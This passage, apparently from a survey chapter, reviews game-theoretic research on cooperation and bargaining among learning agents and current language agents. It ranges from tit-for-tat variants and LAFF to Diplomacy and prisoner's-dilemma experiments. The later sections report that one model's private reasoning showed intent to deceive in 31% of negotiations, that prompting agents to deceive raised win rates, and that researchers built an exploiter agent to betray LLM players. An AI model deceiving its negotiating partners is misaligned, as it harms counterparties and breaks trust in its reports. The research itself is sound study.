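Outside matrix games, moves are not labeled "cooperate" or "defect". For instance, an agent that shares a warehouse with another takes hundreds of small actions, and only their combined effect counts as cooperation or defection. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) adapted tit-for-tat to such environments using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The resulting strategy is called approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

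The agent needs two policies (ways of acting), one for cooperating and one for punishing, and a rule for switching between them. Lerer and Peysakhovich train both policies in self-play. To train the cooperative policy, they reward each player with the sum of both players' points, and to train the punishment policy, they reward each player only with its own points. The agent starts the game with the cooperative policy and runs a defection detector. Whenever the partner does something other than what the cooperative policy recommends, the agent simulates the rest of the game twice, once from the partner's actual move and once from the recommended one. It then adds the difference in the partner's expected points, which is what the partner gained by deviating, to a running total.

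When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the punishment policy. It runs more simulations to choose a punishment long enough that the partner loses at least α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1, and then returns to cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a partner with full knowledge of the agent does best by cooperating, provided that the partner always loses enough when cooperation ends, relative to the most it could gain from a single deviation. The proof assumes that the agent estimates these gains and losses accurately, and that the partner's best reply to the punishment policy, while the punishment lasts, is to play that same policy.

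They tested the agent in Coins, a game on a five-by-five board. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Players do best jointly by collecting only their own color. The table gives average points per game:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | Change from mutual selfishness when facing a selfish player | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
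|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The reciprocal agent scores 5 points (about 7%) less with a copy of itself than the unconditional cooperator does, but its loss to a selfish player is 16 points rather than 58. It is also the only agent in the table whose partner gains by treating it well. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained a new selfish agent against each kind. It learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with the reciprocal agent. This is a better test of exploitability than a match against one fixed opponent, because the learner might discover a way of cheating that the designers overlooked.

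Grim trigger had the same two policies but counted any departure from the recommended action as a defection, and two copies of it did no better than two selfish agents. Many routes to a coin are equally harmless, so it punished partners for taking a different one. The reciprocal agent measures how a move affects the partner's points, and a harmless detour adds nothing to the total on average. A language agent that judged partners by their wording rather than by what they gained from it would be prone to grim trigger's error.

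The agent still has to trade off forgiveness against resistance to exploitation. A higher threshold makes it more tolerant of noise and of its own estimation errors, but gives partners more room to cheat. A higher α deters cheating better, but makes each false alarm more harmful. Because the agent always returns to cooperation after a punishment, a persistent defector can exploit it repeatedly in a long enough game. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, which would slow this exploitation but make the agent less patient with honest partners who make mistakes.

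The detector also relies on knowledge that a negotiator rarely has. The agent must know the partner's payoffs and be able to simulate the game to work out what a deviation was worth. It must also know what counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as maximising the sum of the payoffs, which is natural in a symmetric game like Coins, and they assume that all cooperative policies work together and split the rewards in the same way. If a partner has a different but reasonable idea of a fair split, the agent will record a debit each time the partner takes what it considers its fair share, and will eventually punish it for cheating.

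## Why does a conflict remain when partners are unknown or disagree about fairness?

An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner has to learn how that partner behaves, and learning this can destroy cooperation. Suppose the partner either cooperates unconditionally or plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. The agent earns most by always defecting against an unconditional cooperator (5 points per round) and always cooperating with a grim trigger player (3 points per round). Both partners cooperate for as long as the agent does, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting. If the partner turns out to play grim trigger, the agent then earns at most 1 point per round for the rest of the game.

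Powers and Shoham use this example in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* to show that no learning algorithm can guarantee a best response to both partners. An agent that never defects earns 2 points per round less than it could have against the cooperator, while one that defects even once earns, in the long run, 2 points per round less than it could have against the grim trigger player. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run the test, its average shortfall is 1 point per round against either partner, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller shortfall against both. Running the test raises the agent's average score only if the partner is more likely to be the cooperator than the grim trigger player.

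The agent in this example loses only a chance to exploit somebody, so a developer who wants a cooperative agent might not mind. But the problem also arises between agents that want exactly the same thing. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give a game in which both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner uses format X | Partner uses format Y | Partner works alone |
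|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses format X | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent uses format Y | 0 | 2 | 1 |

(The file formats are only an illustration.) One possible partner uses X until the agent uses Y, and then works alone forever. Another does the same with the formats reversed. The agent could earn 2 per round with either partner, but whichever format it uses first will make one of them stop cooperating for good. Its best option is to pick a format at random, which earns it 1.5 on average. Loftin and Oliehoek grant that such unforgiving partners may seem unrealistic among agents with a common goal, but they find it plausible that an agent would retreat to a safe action when its partner behaves unexpectedly.

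Powers and Shoham suggest two ways around the problem. One is to promise good results only against partners against which no mistake is permanent, for example because they take every action with some small probability whatever has happened before. The other is to lower the target to the best average payoff the agent could still achieve after an arbitrary series of opening moves. Neither makes learning quick, because a partner that returns to cooperation with a probability of one in a thousand per round looks like a constant defector for about a thousand rounds.

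### Regret and disappointment

Researchers usually score learning algorithms by their regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned from its best available strategy if the partner had made the same moves. Regret is a poor guide when the partner reacts to what the agent does, so Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, proposes measuring disappointment instead. Disappointment is the average payoff the agent would have earned by following its best available strategy from the start, with the partner reacting to it, minus the average payoff it did earn.

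Suppose an agent plays twenty rounds against tit-for-tat and can either always cooperate or always defect. If it always cooperates, it earns 3 per round. Its regret is 2 per round, because defecting against the same moves would have earned 5, but its disappointment is zero. If it always defects, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nineteen, an average of 1.2. Its regret is zero, because defection was the best reply to every move tit-for-tat made, but its disappointment is 1.8 per round, because always cooperating would have earned 3. A developer who trained agents to minimise regret would therefore prefer one that always defects, even though it earns less.

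Crandall also proves that no algorithm can guarantee low disappointment against an unknown partner. For example, a partner might cooperate for 100 rounds whatever happens, then cooperate forever if the agent's 100 moves matched a secret sequence and defect forever if they didn't. A strategy that plays the sequence and then defects would average nearly 5 in a long game. An agent that does not know the sequence has about one chance in 10³⁰ of playing it by luck, and otherwise can expect only its security level of 1. Its disappointment is therefore close to 4, the difference between the security level and the highest payoff in the game.

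Few developers would build such a partner, although agents that recognise their own kind by a code of opening moves would resemble it. Results are better against more ordinary partners. Crandall tested four algorithms that switch between ready-made strategies, in ten games with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. The best algorithm's average disappointment fell below 0.05 within 1,000 rounds against each of four partners that do not learn. But none of the algorithms reached low disappointment in that time against partners that were also learning. Another algorithm, which Crandall designed to improve on these, reduced disappointment substantially.

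### Partners that always forgive

The trouble so far has come from partners that hold a mistake against the agent forever, but Loftin and Oliehoek show that assuming forgiving partners is not enough to avoid it. They call a partner open-ended if, whenever the agent commits to one of a given set of strategies, it earns the same long-run average payoff as if it had followed that strategy from the beginning. Grim trigger is not open-ended, because it never forgives a defection.

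Their theorem uses a game in which two players each pick one of *N* actions and get 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. For any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with which the algorithm's long-run average falls short of the best fixed action by at least (or by an arbitrarily small margin less than)

½ × [(*N* − 2)/*N*]²

This is about 0.06 points per round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

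The proof gives the partner a different strategy against each of two kinds of learning algorithm. Against algorithms that eventually settle on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, then rewards only the action the agent was least likely to choose. Against algorithms that never stop experimenting, the partner works out how long the agent is likely to keep its current action, plays at random for that long, and starts matching only afterwards. The agent would then earn 1 per round if it kept the same action, but it nearly always switches before the matching starts. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two strategies to deal with algorithms that might do either.

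The partner in this proof knows the agent's algorithm and uses that knowledge to avoid coordinating, even if coordinating would benefit it, because the proof ignores the partner's payoffs. If the agent's algorithm decides at random whether ever to settle, there may be no computer program that can carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some learning algorithm could succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer could run. So the theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but a developer can still hope to do well with the partners an agent is likely to meet.

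Earlier guarantees relied on the stronger assumption that the agent can judge any strategy by trying it for some fixed number of rounds. Partners that learn in ordinary ways can violate this assumption. For example, a partner using fictitious play chooses the best reply to the average of everything the agent has done so far. If the agent has used format X for 1,000 rounds, this partner will not switch to Y until the agent has used Y for about 1,000 more. An agent that tried Y for only 500 rounds would wrongly conclude that Y never works.

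Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, prove a related result for a demanding form of regret that allows all players to respond to the history of play. In general, an agent can bring its average regret towards zero only if its opponents have imperfect recall and it compares itself with strategies that also forget and that change slowly. A language agent that can see the whole transcript of a negotiation may not forget much. Loftin and Oliehoek prefer to restrict partners' motives, assuming that a partner adapts only in ways that make sense given its beliefs about the agent. This assumption seems fair for a company's negotiating agent, but they leave designing algorithms that use it to future work.

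### When both sides are fair

Knowing the partner's strategy would not remove the conflict, because the two sides may still want different agreements. Stastny and colleagues study this in the game that illustrated the welfare functions earlier, an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers (the row player's payoff comes first):

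| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If one company trains the row agent to maximise the sum of the payoffs (which favours Bach) and another trains the column agent to maximise the smaller payoff (which favours Stravinsky), the agents go to different concerts and both get nothing. Neither is cheating, since nobody gains from a mismatch. Each could guarantee itself more by choosing randomly between the two concerts in the right proportions. The row agent would then average 4/3 and the column agent 2/3, whatever the other does.

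Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, where the agents were trained on inconsistent but defensible welfare functions. It cannot arise in a symmetric game if the players can toss a coin that both can see, because every impartial welfare function then recommends the coin toss. Impartiality also excludes some demands in asymmetric games. If one equilibrium gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial function would choose the second. Swapping its payoffs gives 11 and 1, and both players do better with 15 and 10. In the game above, however, each side can honestly claim that its demand is fair.

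Language agents bargain differently from people and from statistical agents. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models bargained conservatively and accepted most offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and statistical agents built to maximise their surplus often rejected offers. Even agents that share a fairness norm can still divide resources badly. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language agents divided resources for projects with different needs. The two agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a suboptimal allocation. Dividing equally let the agents avoid finding out what each of them needed.

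Stastny and colleagues measured the damage from normative disagreement using two training methods. They modified the first, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, so that its cooperative policy could maximise any chosen welfare function. The second was LOLA, an early form of opponent shaping (training an agent to account for how its behavior changes what other learning agents do). Both methods usually led to cooperation in cross-play in the prisoner's dilemma and in Coins, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games, agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, and agents with different functions did much worse. This can happen even when developers don't choose different welfare functions. Separate LOLA runs, which were given no welfare function, settled on different concerts.

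Their second bargaining game is a variant of Coins. Two players can pick up a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them than to the other. Each player can also pick up disagreement coins of its own color alone. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total, while an inequality-averse welfare function lets the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin now and then. A utilitarian agent can mistake this for defection and punish it. Here are the cross-play scores, where 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by one of the two welfare functions and 0 means that cooperation failed:

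| First player accepts | Second player: utilitarian only | Second player: inequality-averse only | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement did harm in only one of the two mismatched pairings. When the norms were swapped, the score was 0.92, presumably because each player asked for less than its partner was willing to give. Different norms are therefore dangerous when each agent holds the one that favours itself, which is also the one its developer has most reason to choose.

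### Flexible agents and stubborn partners

The last row and column of the table show the remedy that Stastny and colleagues tried, a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. When the partner departs from the expected behavior, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another welfare function and, if so, draws again from its own set. It punishes only what it still classifies as defection. In the worst pairing, making the second player norm-adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first player norm-adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

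But a flexible agent ends up playing the norm of a stubborn partner. If the row agent accepts either concert and the column agent accepts only Stravinsky, the row agent keeps redrawing until it chooses Stravinsky, and earns 2. Two flexible agents that redraw at random would end up at each concert half the time, for an average of 3 and 1.5. The developers' choices therefore form a game of their own:

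| | Column agent flexible | Column agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Row agent insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does better with a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. If both expect flexibility and deploy stubborn agents to exploit it, both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues show with a general argument that a more careful design cannot remove the conflict entirely. Suppose the row agent enforces the Bach equilibrium, the column agent enforces the Stravinsky equilibrium, and neither gives a partner any reason to deviate. The column agent must then hold every row player to 2 points or less, because a row player who could get more would abandon the Stravinsky equilibrium. Likewise, the row agent must hold every column player to 1 point. When the two agents meet,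 they can get at most 2 and 1. Compared with either concert, this leaves one agent worse off and the other no better off.

They could reach this ceiling by going to Bach together a third of the time, going to Stravinsky together a third of the time, and missing each other in the remaining third. They miss each other deliberately, so that neither gains by being stubborn. If the row agent avoided these misses by going to Stravinsky whenever its partner insisted, a column player who would have settled for 1 could get 2 by insisting, a deviation gain of 1. An agent therefore cannot both have zero deviation gain and reach efficient outcomes with partners who hold a rival norm. This is true even if the agents can exchange messages.

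### An algorithm that leads and follows

The clash between stubborn and flexible agents has the structure of the game of Chicken, which is where DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, begin their reply. Their version has these payoffs:

| | Partner yields | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Agent insists | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

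A learning algorithm that only adapts to its partner is a follower. If the partner always insists, a follower learns to yield, because yielding earns 0.25 and insisting earns 0. A leader commits to a strategy and lets the partner adapt. The most aggressive leader, a bully, commits to the strategy that would earn it the most if the partner followed, which in Chicken means always insisting. Bullies therefore do well against followers, so a developer who expects to meet followers has a strong incentive to deploy a bully.

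DiGiovanni and Tewari use the egalitarian bargaining solution as their standard of fairness. It is the outcome with the highest egalitarian welfare when the players' security levels serve as the disagreement point. In Chicken, where both security levels are 0.25, the players reach this solution by taking turns insisting or by tossing a shared coin each round to decide who insists. Each then averages 0.625.

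An agent can lead a partner to this solution only if departing from it doesn't pay. Let *u* be the partner's average payoff under the agreement, *s* its security level, *r* the most it can gain in one round by deviating, and *K* the number of rounds of punishment. The agreement is enforceable if, for some positive margin ε,

*K* × *u* ≥ *K* × *s* + *r* + ε

The left side is what the partner earns by keeping the agreement for *K* rounds, and the right side is what it earns if it takes the gain from deviating and then gets only its security level for *K* rounds. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, *u* is 3, *s* is 1 and *r* is 2. With one round of punishment, the condition is 3 ≥ 3 + ε, which fails because the punishment only cancels the gain. With two rounds, it is 6 ≥ 4 + ε, which holds for any margin up to 2. Tit-for-tat deters a single defection with just one round of retaliation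 because it makes the partner accept 0, less than its security level, before cooperation resumes. In Chicken, a player who breaks the alternation always loses at least 0.25 immediately, so the agreement needs no punishment.

The algorithm, called LAFF for "Lead and Follow Fairly", switches among four sub-algorithms:

- The conditional follower learns a best response, but starts enforcing the egalitarian solution if its average payoff stays too far below a fairness threshold.
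- The bully leader enforces the deal that is best for LAFF.
- The egalitarian leader enforces the egalitarian solution.
- The conditional maximin player guarantees LAFF its security level, but switches to enforcing the egalitarian solution if the partner earns more than its egalitarian share.

LAFF starts with high hopes and lowers them as evidence comes in. It begins as a follower and then tries bullying, in both cases aiming for the bully's payoff. If its average stays below this target by more than chance would explain, it aims for the egalitarian payoff, first as a follower and then as a leader. After that it settles for its security level. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, it achieves the following in a long enough game, provided that the egalitarian solution is enforceable:

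| Partner | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule based on recent rounds, and LAFF can reach its fairness threshold against it | LAFF earns as much as any strategy could against this partner |
| Learns a best response and accepts any enforceable deal | LAFF earns the bully's payoff |
| Learns a best response but accepts no less than its egalitarian share | LAFF earns its own egalitarian share |
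| Behaves arbitrarily, but earns less than its egalitarian share when LAFF plays safe | LAFF earns its security level |
| Follows a fixed rule that would keep LAFF below its threshold while earning the partner more than its egalitarian share if LAFF played safe | The partner earns no more than its egalitarian share |

The result does not contradict the grim trigger problem, because DiGiovanni and Tewari require partners with fixed rules to take every action with some probability, as in Powers and Shoham's first remedy. The second row shows that LAFF enforces fairness only when it has to, and takes as much as it can from a partner that lets it.

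DiGiovanni and Tewari also ran a tournament of eight algorithms in 11 games, with 200,000 rounds per game and payoffs between 0 and 1. A bully earned an average of 0.85 per round against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that acts as a follower, but 0.61 against LAFF. Two copies of LAFF earned 0.77 and 0.74, and two bullies earned 0.48 and 0.44. If users could choose any of the eight algorithms, two who both chose LAFF would have no reason to switch. But neither would two users who chose a bully and Q-learning, so users who each hoped to be the bully could still end up with two bullies.

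### What LAFF gives up

Refusing to reward a bully lowers an agent's payoff when the bully has already committed itself. In the tournament, LAFF earned 0.55 against the bully while Q-learning earned 0.68. Chicken shows how this happens. Against a partner that always insists, LAFF ends up playing its half of the alternation, yielding in half the rounds and insisting in the rest. The partner averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would have earned by taking turns. But LAFF averages 0.125, only half its security level, because it has given up some protection against the worst case to lower its deviation gain.

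This sacrifice makes sense if partners know about LAFF before they choose their strategies. A company that reads LAFF's published rules has no reason to deploy a bully against it. But a partner that committed to its strategy without knowing about LAFF, or that cannot change course, will not be deterred, and both sides lose. LAFF therefore depends on reputation or disclosure, unlike an agent that only protects its security level. DiGiovanni and Tewari's proof also covers only bullies that follow a fixed rule, so it does not rule out that a partner that keeps adapting could exploit LAFF.

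The guarantees also take many rounds to apply, while two companies negotiating a supply contract might exchange only twenty offers. In the proofs, LAFF's total shortfall grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds. In three of the games, the shortfall against a simple follower and against a forgiving form of tit-for-tat was still growing steadily after 200,000 rounds.

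LAFF also requires both players' payoffs to be known. In *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues study how to find the egalitarian solution when payoffs are random and the players have to learn them, but DiGiovanni and Tewari note that the resulting algorithm has proven guarantees only when it plays with itself. In a negotiation, the other side may also prefer to keep its payoffs secret, and agreeing to split the surplus evenly does not help much if each side can misstate its payoffs. In the $20 purchase, if the buyer's agent pretends that its limit is $110 rather than $120, an even split of the apparent surplus gives a price of $105 instead of $110.

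The remaining difficulty is agreeing on the fair point. LAFF compares its payoff with a fixed threshold, and two developers can set different thresholds even if both call themselves egalitarian. In the Bach or Stravinsky game above, if a developer measures each player's gain from the 0 it gets when the two fail to coordinate, the fairest outcome is Stravinsky every time, which gives each player 2. If another measures from the security levels of 4/3 and 2/3, as DiGiovanni and Tewari do, the fairest outcome is a mixture of the two concerts worth about 2.44 to the row player and 1.78 to the column player. A LAFF agent in the row seat that used this second outcome as its threshold would treat a partner who insisted on 2 each as a bully. A lower threshold would make the agent more tolerant, but would also let real bullies exploit it more. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold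 may prevent cooperation with partners who follow other reasonable standards.

### Bargaining without an agreed fair point

An agent can accept some deals it considers unfair without rewarding partners for exaggerated claims. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes accepting such a deal only if the partner also does worse than it would have under the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose the agent considers 12 points each fair, its partner considers 11 for the agent and 13 for itself fair, and each gets 8 if they fail to agree. Accepting 11 while the partner gets 13 would encourage partners to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But the agent can safely accept 10 while the partner gets 11, because the partner gets less than the 12 it would have got from an equal split. The partner can accept this deal on the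 same principle, because the agent gets less than the 11 that the partner considers fair.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested going straight to 11 for the agent and 12 for the partner, so that each side gets what the other considers fair for it. This wastes only 1 of the 24 points and corresponds to the ceiling of 2 and 1 in Bach or Stravinsky. But the partner loses nothing by exaggerating. If it claimed that only 9 was fair for the agent, it would still get 12, while the agent's payoff would fall to 9. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the partner's payoff falls each time it raises its claim, but more is wasted when the disagreement is honest. The agent must also account for what the partner can get elsewhere. A buyer who accepts a smaller order at a better price has lost nothing if it can buy the rest on the same terms from another seller.

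Safe Pareto improvements require no standard of fairness. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes them as changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, each agent could keep its original demand but add a clause for when the demands clash. Both agents would then propose a less harmful outcome and adopt it if their proposals match. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives conditions under which self-interested agents would choose such clauses. With one version of these clauses, no agent does worse than if it had given in completely. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents would then get at least 2 and 1 when their demands clash, instead of 0 and 0.

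These results assume that the agents know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, and that they commit simultaneously. The opportunity to adopt such a clause may disappear if one agent commits first, or if both lock in incompatible demands before either has considered it. The clause could also encourage greedier demands, because an agent has less to fear from a clash if it expects the clause to soften the outcome. A sensible partner would therefore agree to the clause only if it had some assurance that demands would not rise in response. DiGiovanni lists the form this assurance should take as an open question.

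## Are current language agents too trusting or too selfish?

Researchers designed the strategies discussed so far for particular games. Most companies that deploy a language agent instead take a general-purpose model, write it a prompt and accept whatever strategy its training produced. In tests, some of these agents kept trusting a partner that was attacking them, while others defected on partners that had always cooperated. GPT-4 was too trusting in one game and too unforgiving in another.

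### Trust without retaliation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power, exchange private messages and fight over provinces called supply centers. Only one player can win, so cooperation never lasts. In 2023 Mukobi and colleagues changed the scoring to make lasting cooperation worthwhile. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player earns one point every winter for each supply center it holds, minus one for each of its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Everyone does well if everyone disarms early, but a country without units is easy to invade. They proved that early disarmament can be an equilibrium on a simplified board if the other players retaliate together against anyone who breaks the peace.

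GPT-4, an earlier version of GPT-4 without chatbot training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B played ten-year games. In self-play, the score was the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average yearly points, a form of Nash welfare. GPT-4 scored highest. It and Claude 2.0 beat a policy of random moves, but many of the others did not.

To measure deviation gain, the team built an exploiter that plays in three phases. It starts as an ordinary GPT-4 player. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to a program trained on standard Diplomacy by reinforcement learning and begins conquering. When it holds more than ten supply centers, or only two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, disbands its army and collects points. The team had first tried prompting language models to exploit the other players,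 but that worked much less well.

A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. Adding a second lowered the measured gain, because the two had to share their conquests and the measure records only the less successful one. The victims disarmed next to aggressive neighbors, failed to organise a joint defence and kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had started attacking. They showed the trust that reciprocity involves but not the retaliation. The evidence is thin, since the team ran five self-play games per model and only one game for each set of exploiters.

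GPT-4 was much less patient in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than in Diplomacy. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), it defected for good after its partner defected once, even if the partner then went back to cooperating. By contrast, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 retaliated less than people typically do in a study by Fontana and colleagues. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are told about every defection, whereas a Diplomacy player has to infer betrayal from troop movements while the attacker sends friendly messages. GPT-4 may therefore have been credulous in Diplomacy because it failed to recognise betrayal, not because it was willing to tolerate it.

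### Deals that agents accept too easily

Later models still give a lot away when they negotiate. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a game based on Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories and the first to hold two secretly assigned regions wins. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to support an opponent, but nothing makes them keep their promises. Forty people played 82 games, each against three agents. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers then had agents play from the same starting positions without people:

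| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The paper's introduction gives 73.5% instead of 83.5% for people's deals, which would widen the gap. The differences between people and the average agent in counteroffers and kept agreements could be due to chance, but the difference in promised troops could not.

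Agents that readily accepted deals did not always do worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted more deals outright than people did and won about as often. A player loses little by making a non-binding promise that it can break later, and Gemini's private reasoning showed an intent to deceive in 31% of its negotiations.

Changing one agent's prompt gives stronger evidence of softness. Over 162 starting positions, an unmodified agent won 22.2% of games. Prompting it to demand more raised this to 30.9%, and it still reached a deal in about 95% of its negotiations, so its opponents seem to have accepted worse terms. Prompting it to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%. In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues needed a specially trained program to exploit language agents effectively, but here a change of prompt was enough. These win rates are averages over strong and weak models, so they don't show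 which of the six were soft. They also don't show whether tougher bargaining lowers social welfare, because only one player can win and the extra wins were taken from other players.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper, compares language models with equilibrium play in auctions, markets and public-goods games, and tests them against rational and hostile opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way under pressure and let extreme opening offers sway them. They also reached inefficient outcomes in simple games, which is a fault even if they were being generous. Distance from equilibrium alone would be weaker evidence of a fault, because agents that all contribute in a public-goods game are far from the equilibrium of giving nothing and are better off for it.

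How much an agent loses by conceding easily depends on whom it negotiates with. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail experiments in which buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. That loss is small on one purchase but large for a company that buys everything this way.

### Cooperation rates across providers and generations

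Some models barely cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, most for ten rounds, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. The models performed similarly to one another in coordination and competitive games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

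The two ends of that range come from different tests. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, themselves and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials per pairing. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, met only the scripted strategies, with one trial each. Since a reciprocal agent cooperates less when its opponents defect more, the overall rates of the two groups are not strictly comparable. A better guide is how each model responds to its partner's previous move:

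| Model | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does, so the choice of opponents cannot explain its score. Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to generous tit-for-tat. It forgives about one defection in twenty, far below the one in three at which forgiveness starts to reward cheating in the standard game. The Gemini 3 models' percentages fit either grim trigger or tit-for-tat, because both strategies defect after every defection. Affonso calls these models grudge-holders and likens them to grim trigger, but telling the two strategies apart would require checking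 whether the models resume cooperating after their partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which no known strategy recommends.

Otherwise similar models behave differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds but in none in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of games in the tenth round. It had started near 100%, and much of the decline was probably a response to scripted opponents that had defected on it. Affonso did not pair the two models, but if they cooperated with each other for nine rounds and then played the last as they usually do with a cooperative partner, Gemini would defect, Claude would cooperate, and they would finish with 32 and 27 points respectively. Claude's reasoning mentioned fairness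 and mutual benefit even in the last round, but Affonso allows that it may just not have reasoned backward from the end.

A developer's new model can cooperate much more or much less than its previous one. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8% (Gemini 3). All six faced the same pool of opponents. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time against the scripted strategies, so the decline did not extend to every new OpenAI model. A company that upgrades to a later model therefore cannot rely on test results from an earlier one.

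A high cooperation rate also does not imply soft bargaining. In games where each side demands a share of a fixed sum, models that played each other demanded between 32% and 51% on average, regardless of how much they cooperated elsewhere.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports more favorable results. Language models played a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies, in matches that lasted 50 rounds or a random number averaging 20. The models did about as well as the best classical strategies. They generally opened by cooperating, retaliated when provoked and sometimes forgave. When a partner changed strategy midway, the best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust, compared with 5.4 for ten human players.

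This is weak evidence, however. Singh and colleagues do not name the models, and elsewhere in the paper they state that people adapt faster. Their figures also look inconsistent. Against fixed strategies, the best model supposedly cooperated 81.4% of the time and earned 4.25 points. Cooperating earns at most 3 points and defecting at most 5, so if both figures cover the same rounds, the model could have averaged no more than

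0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 ≈ 3.37

### When reasoning reduces giving

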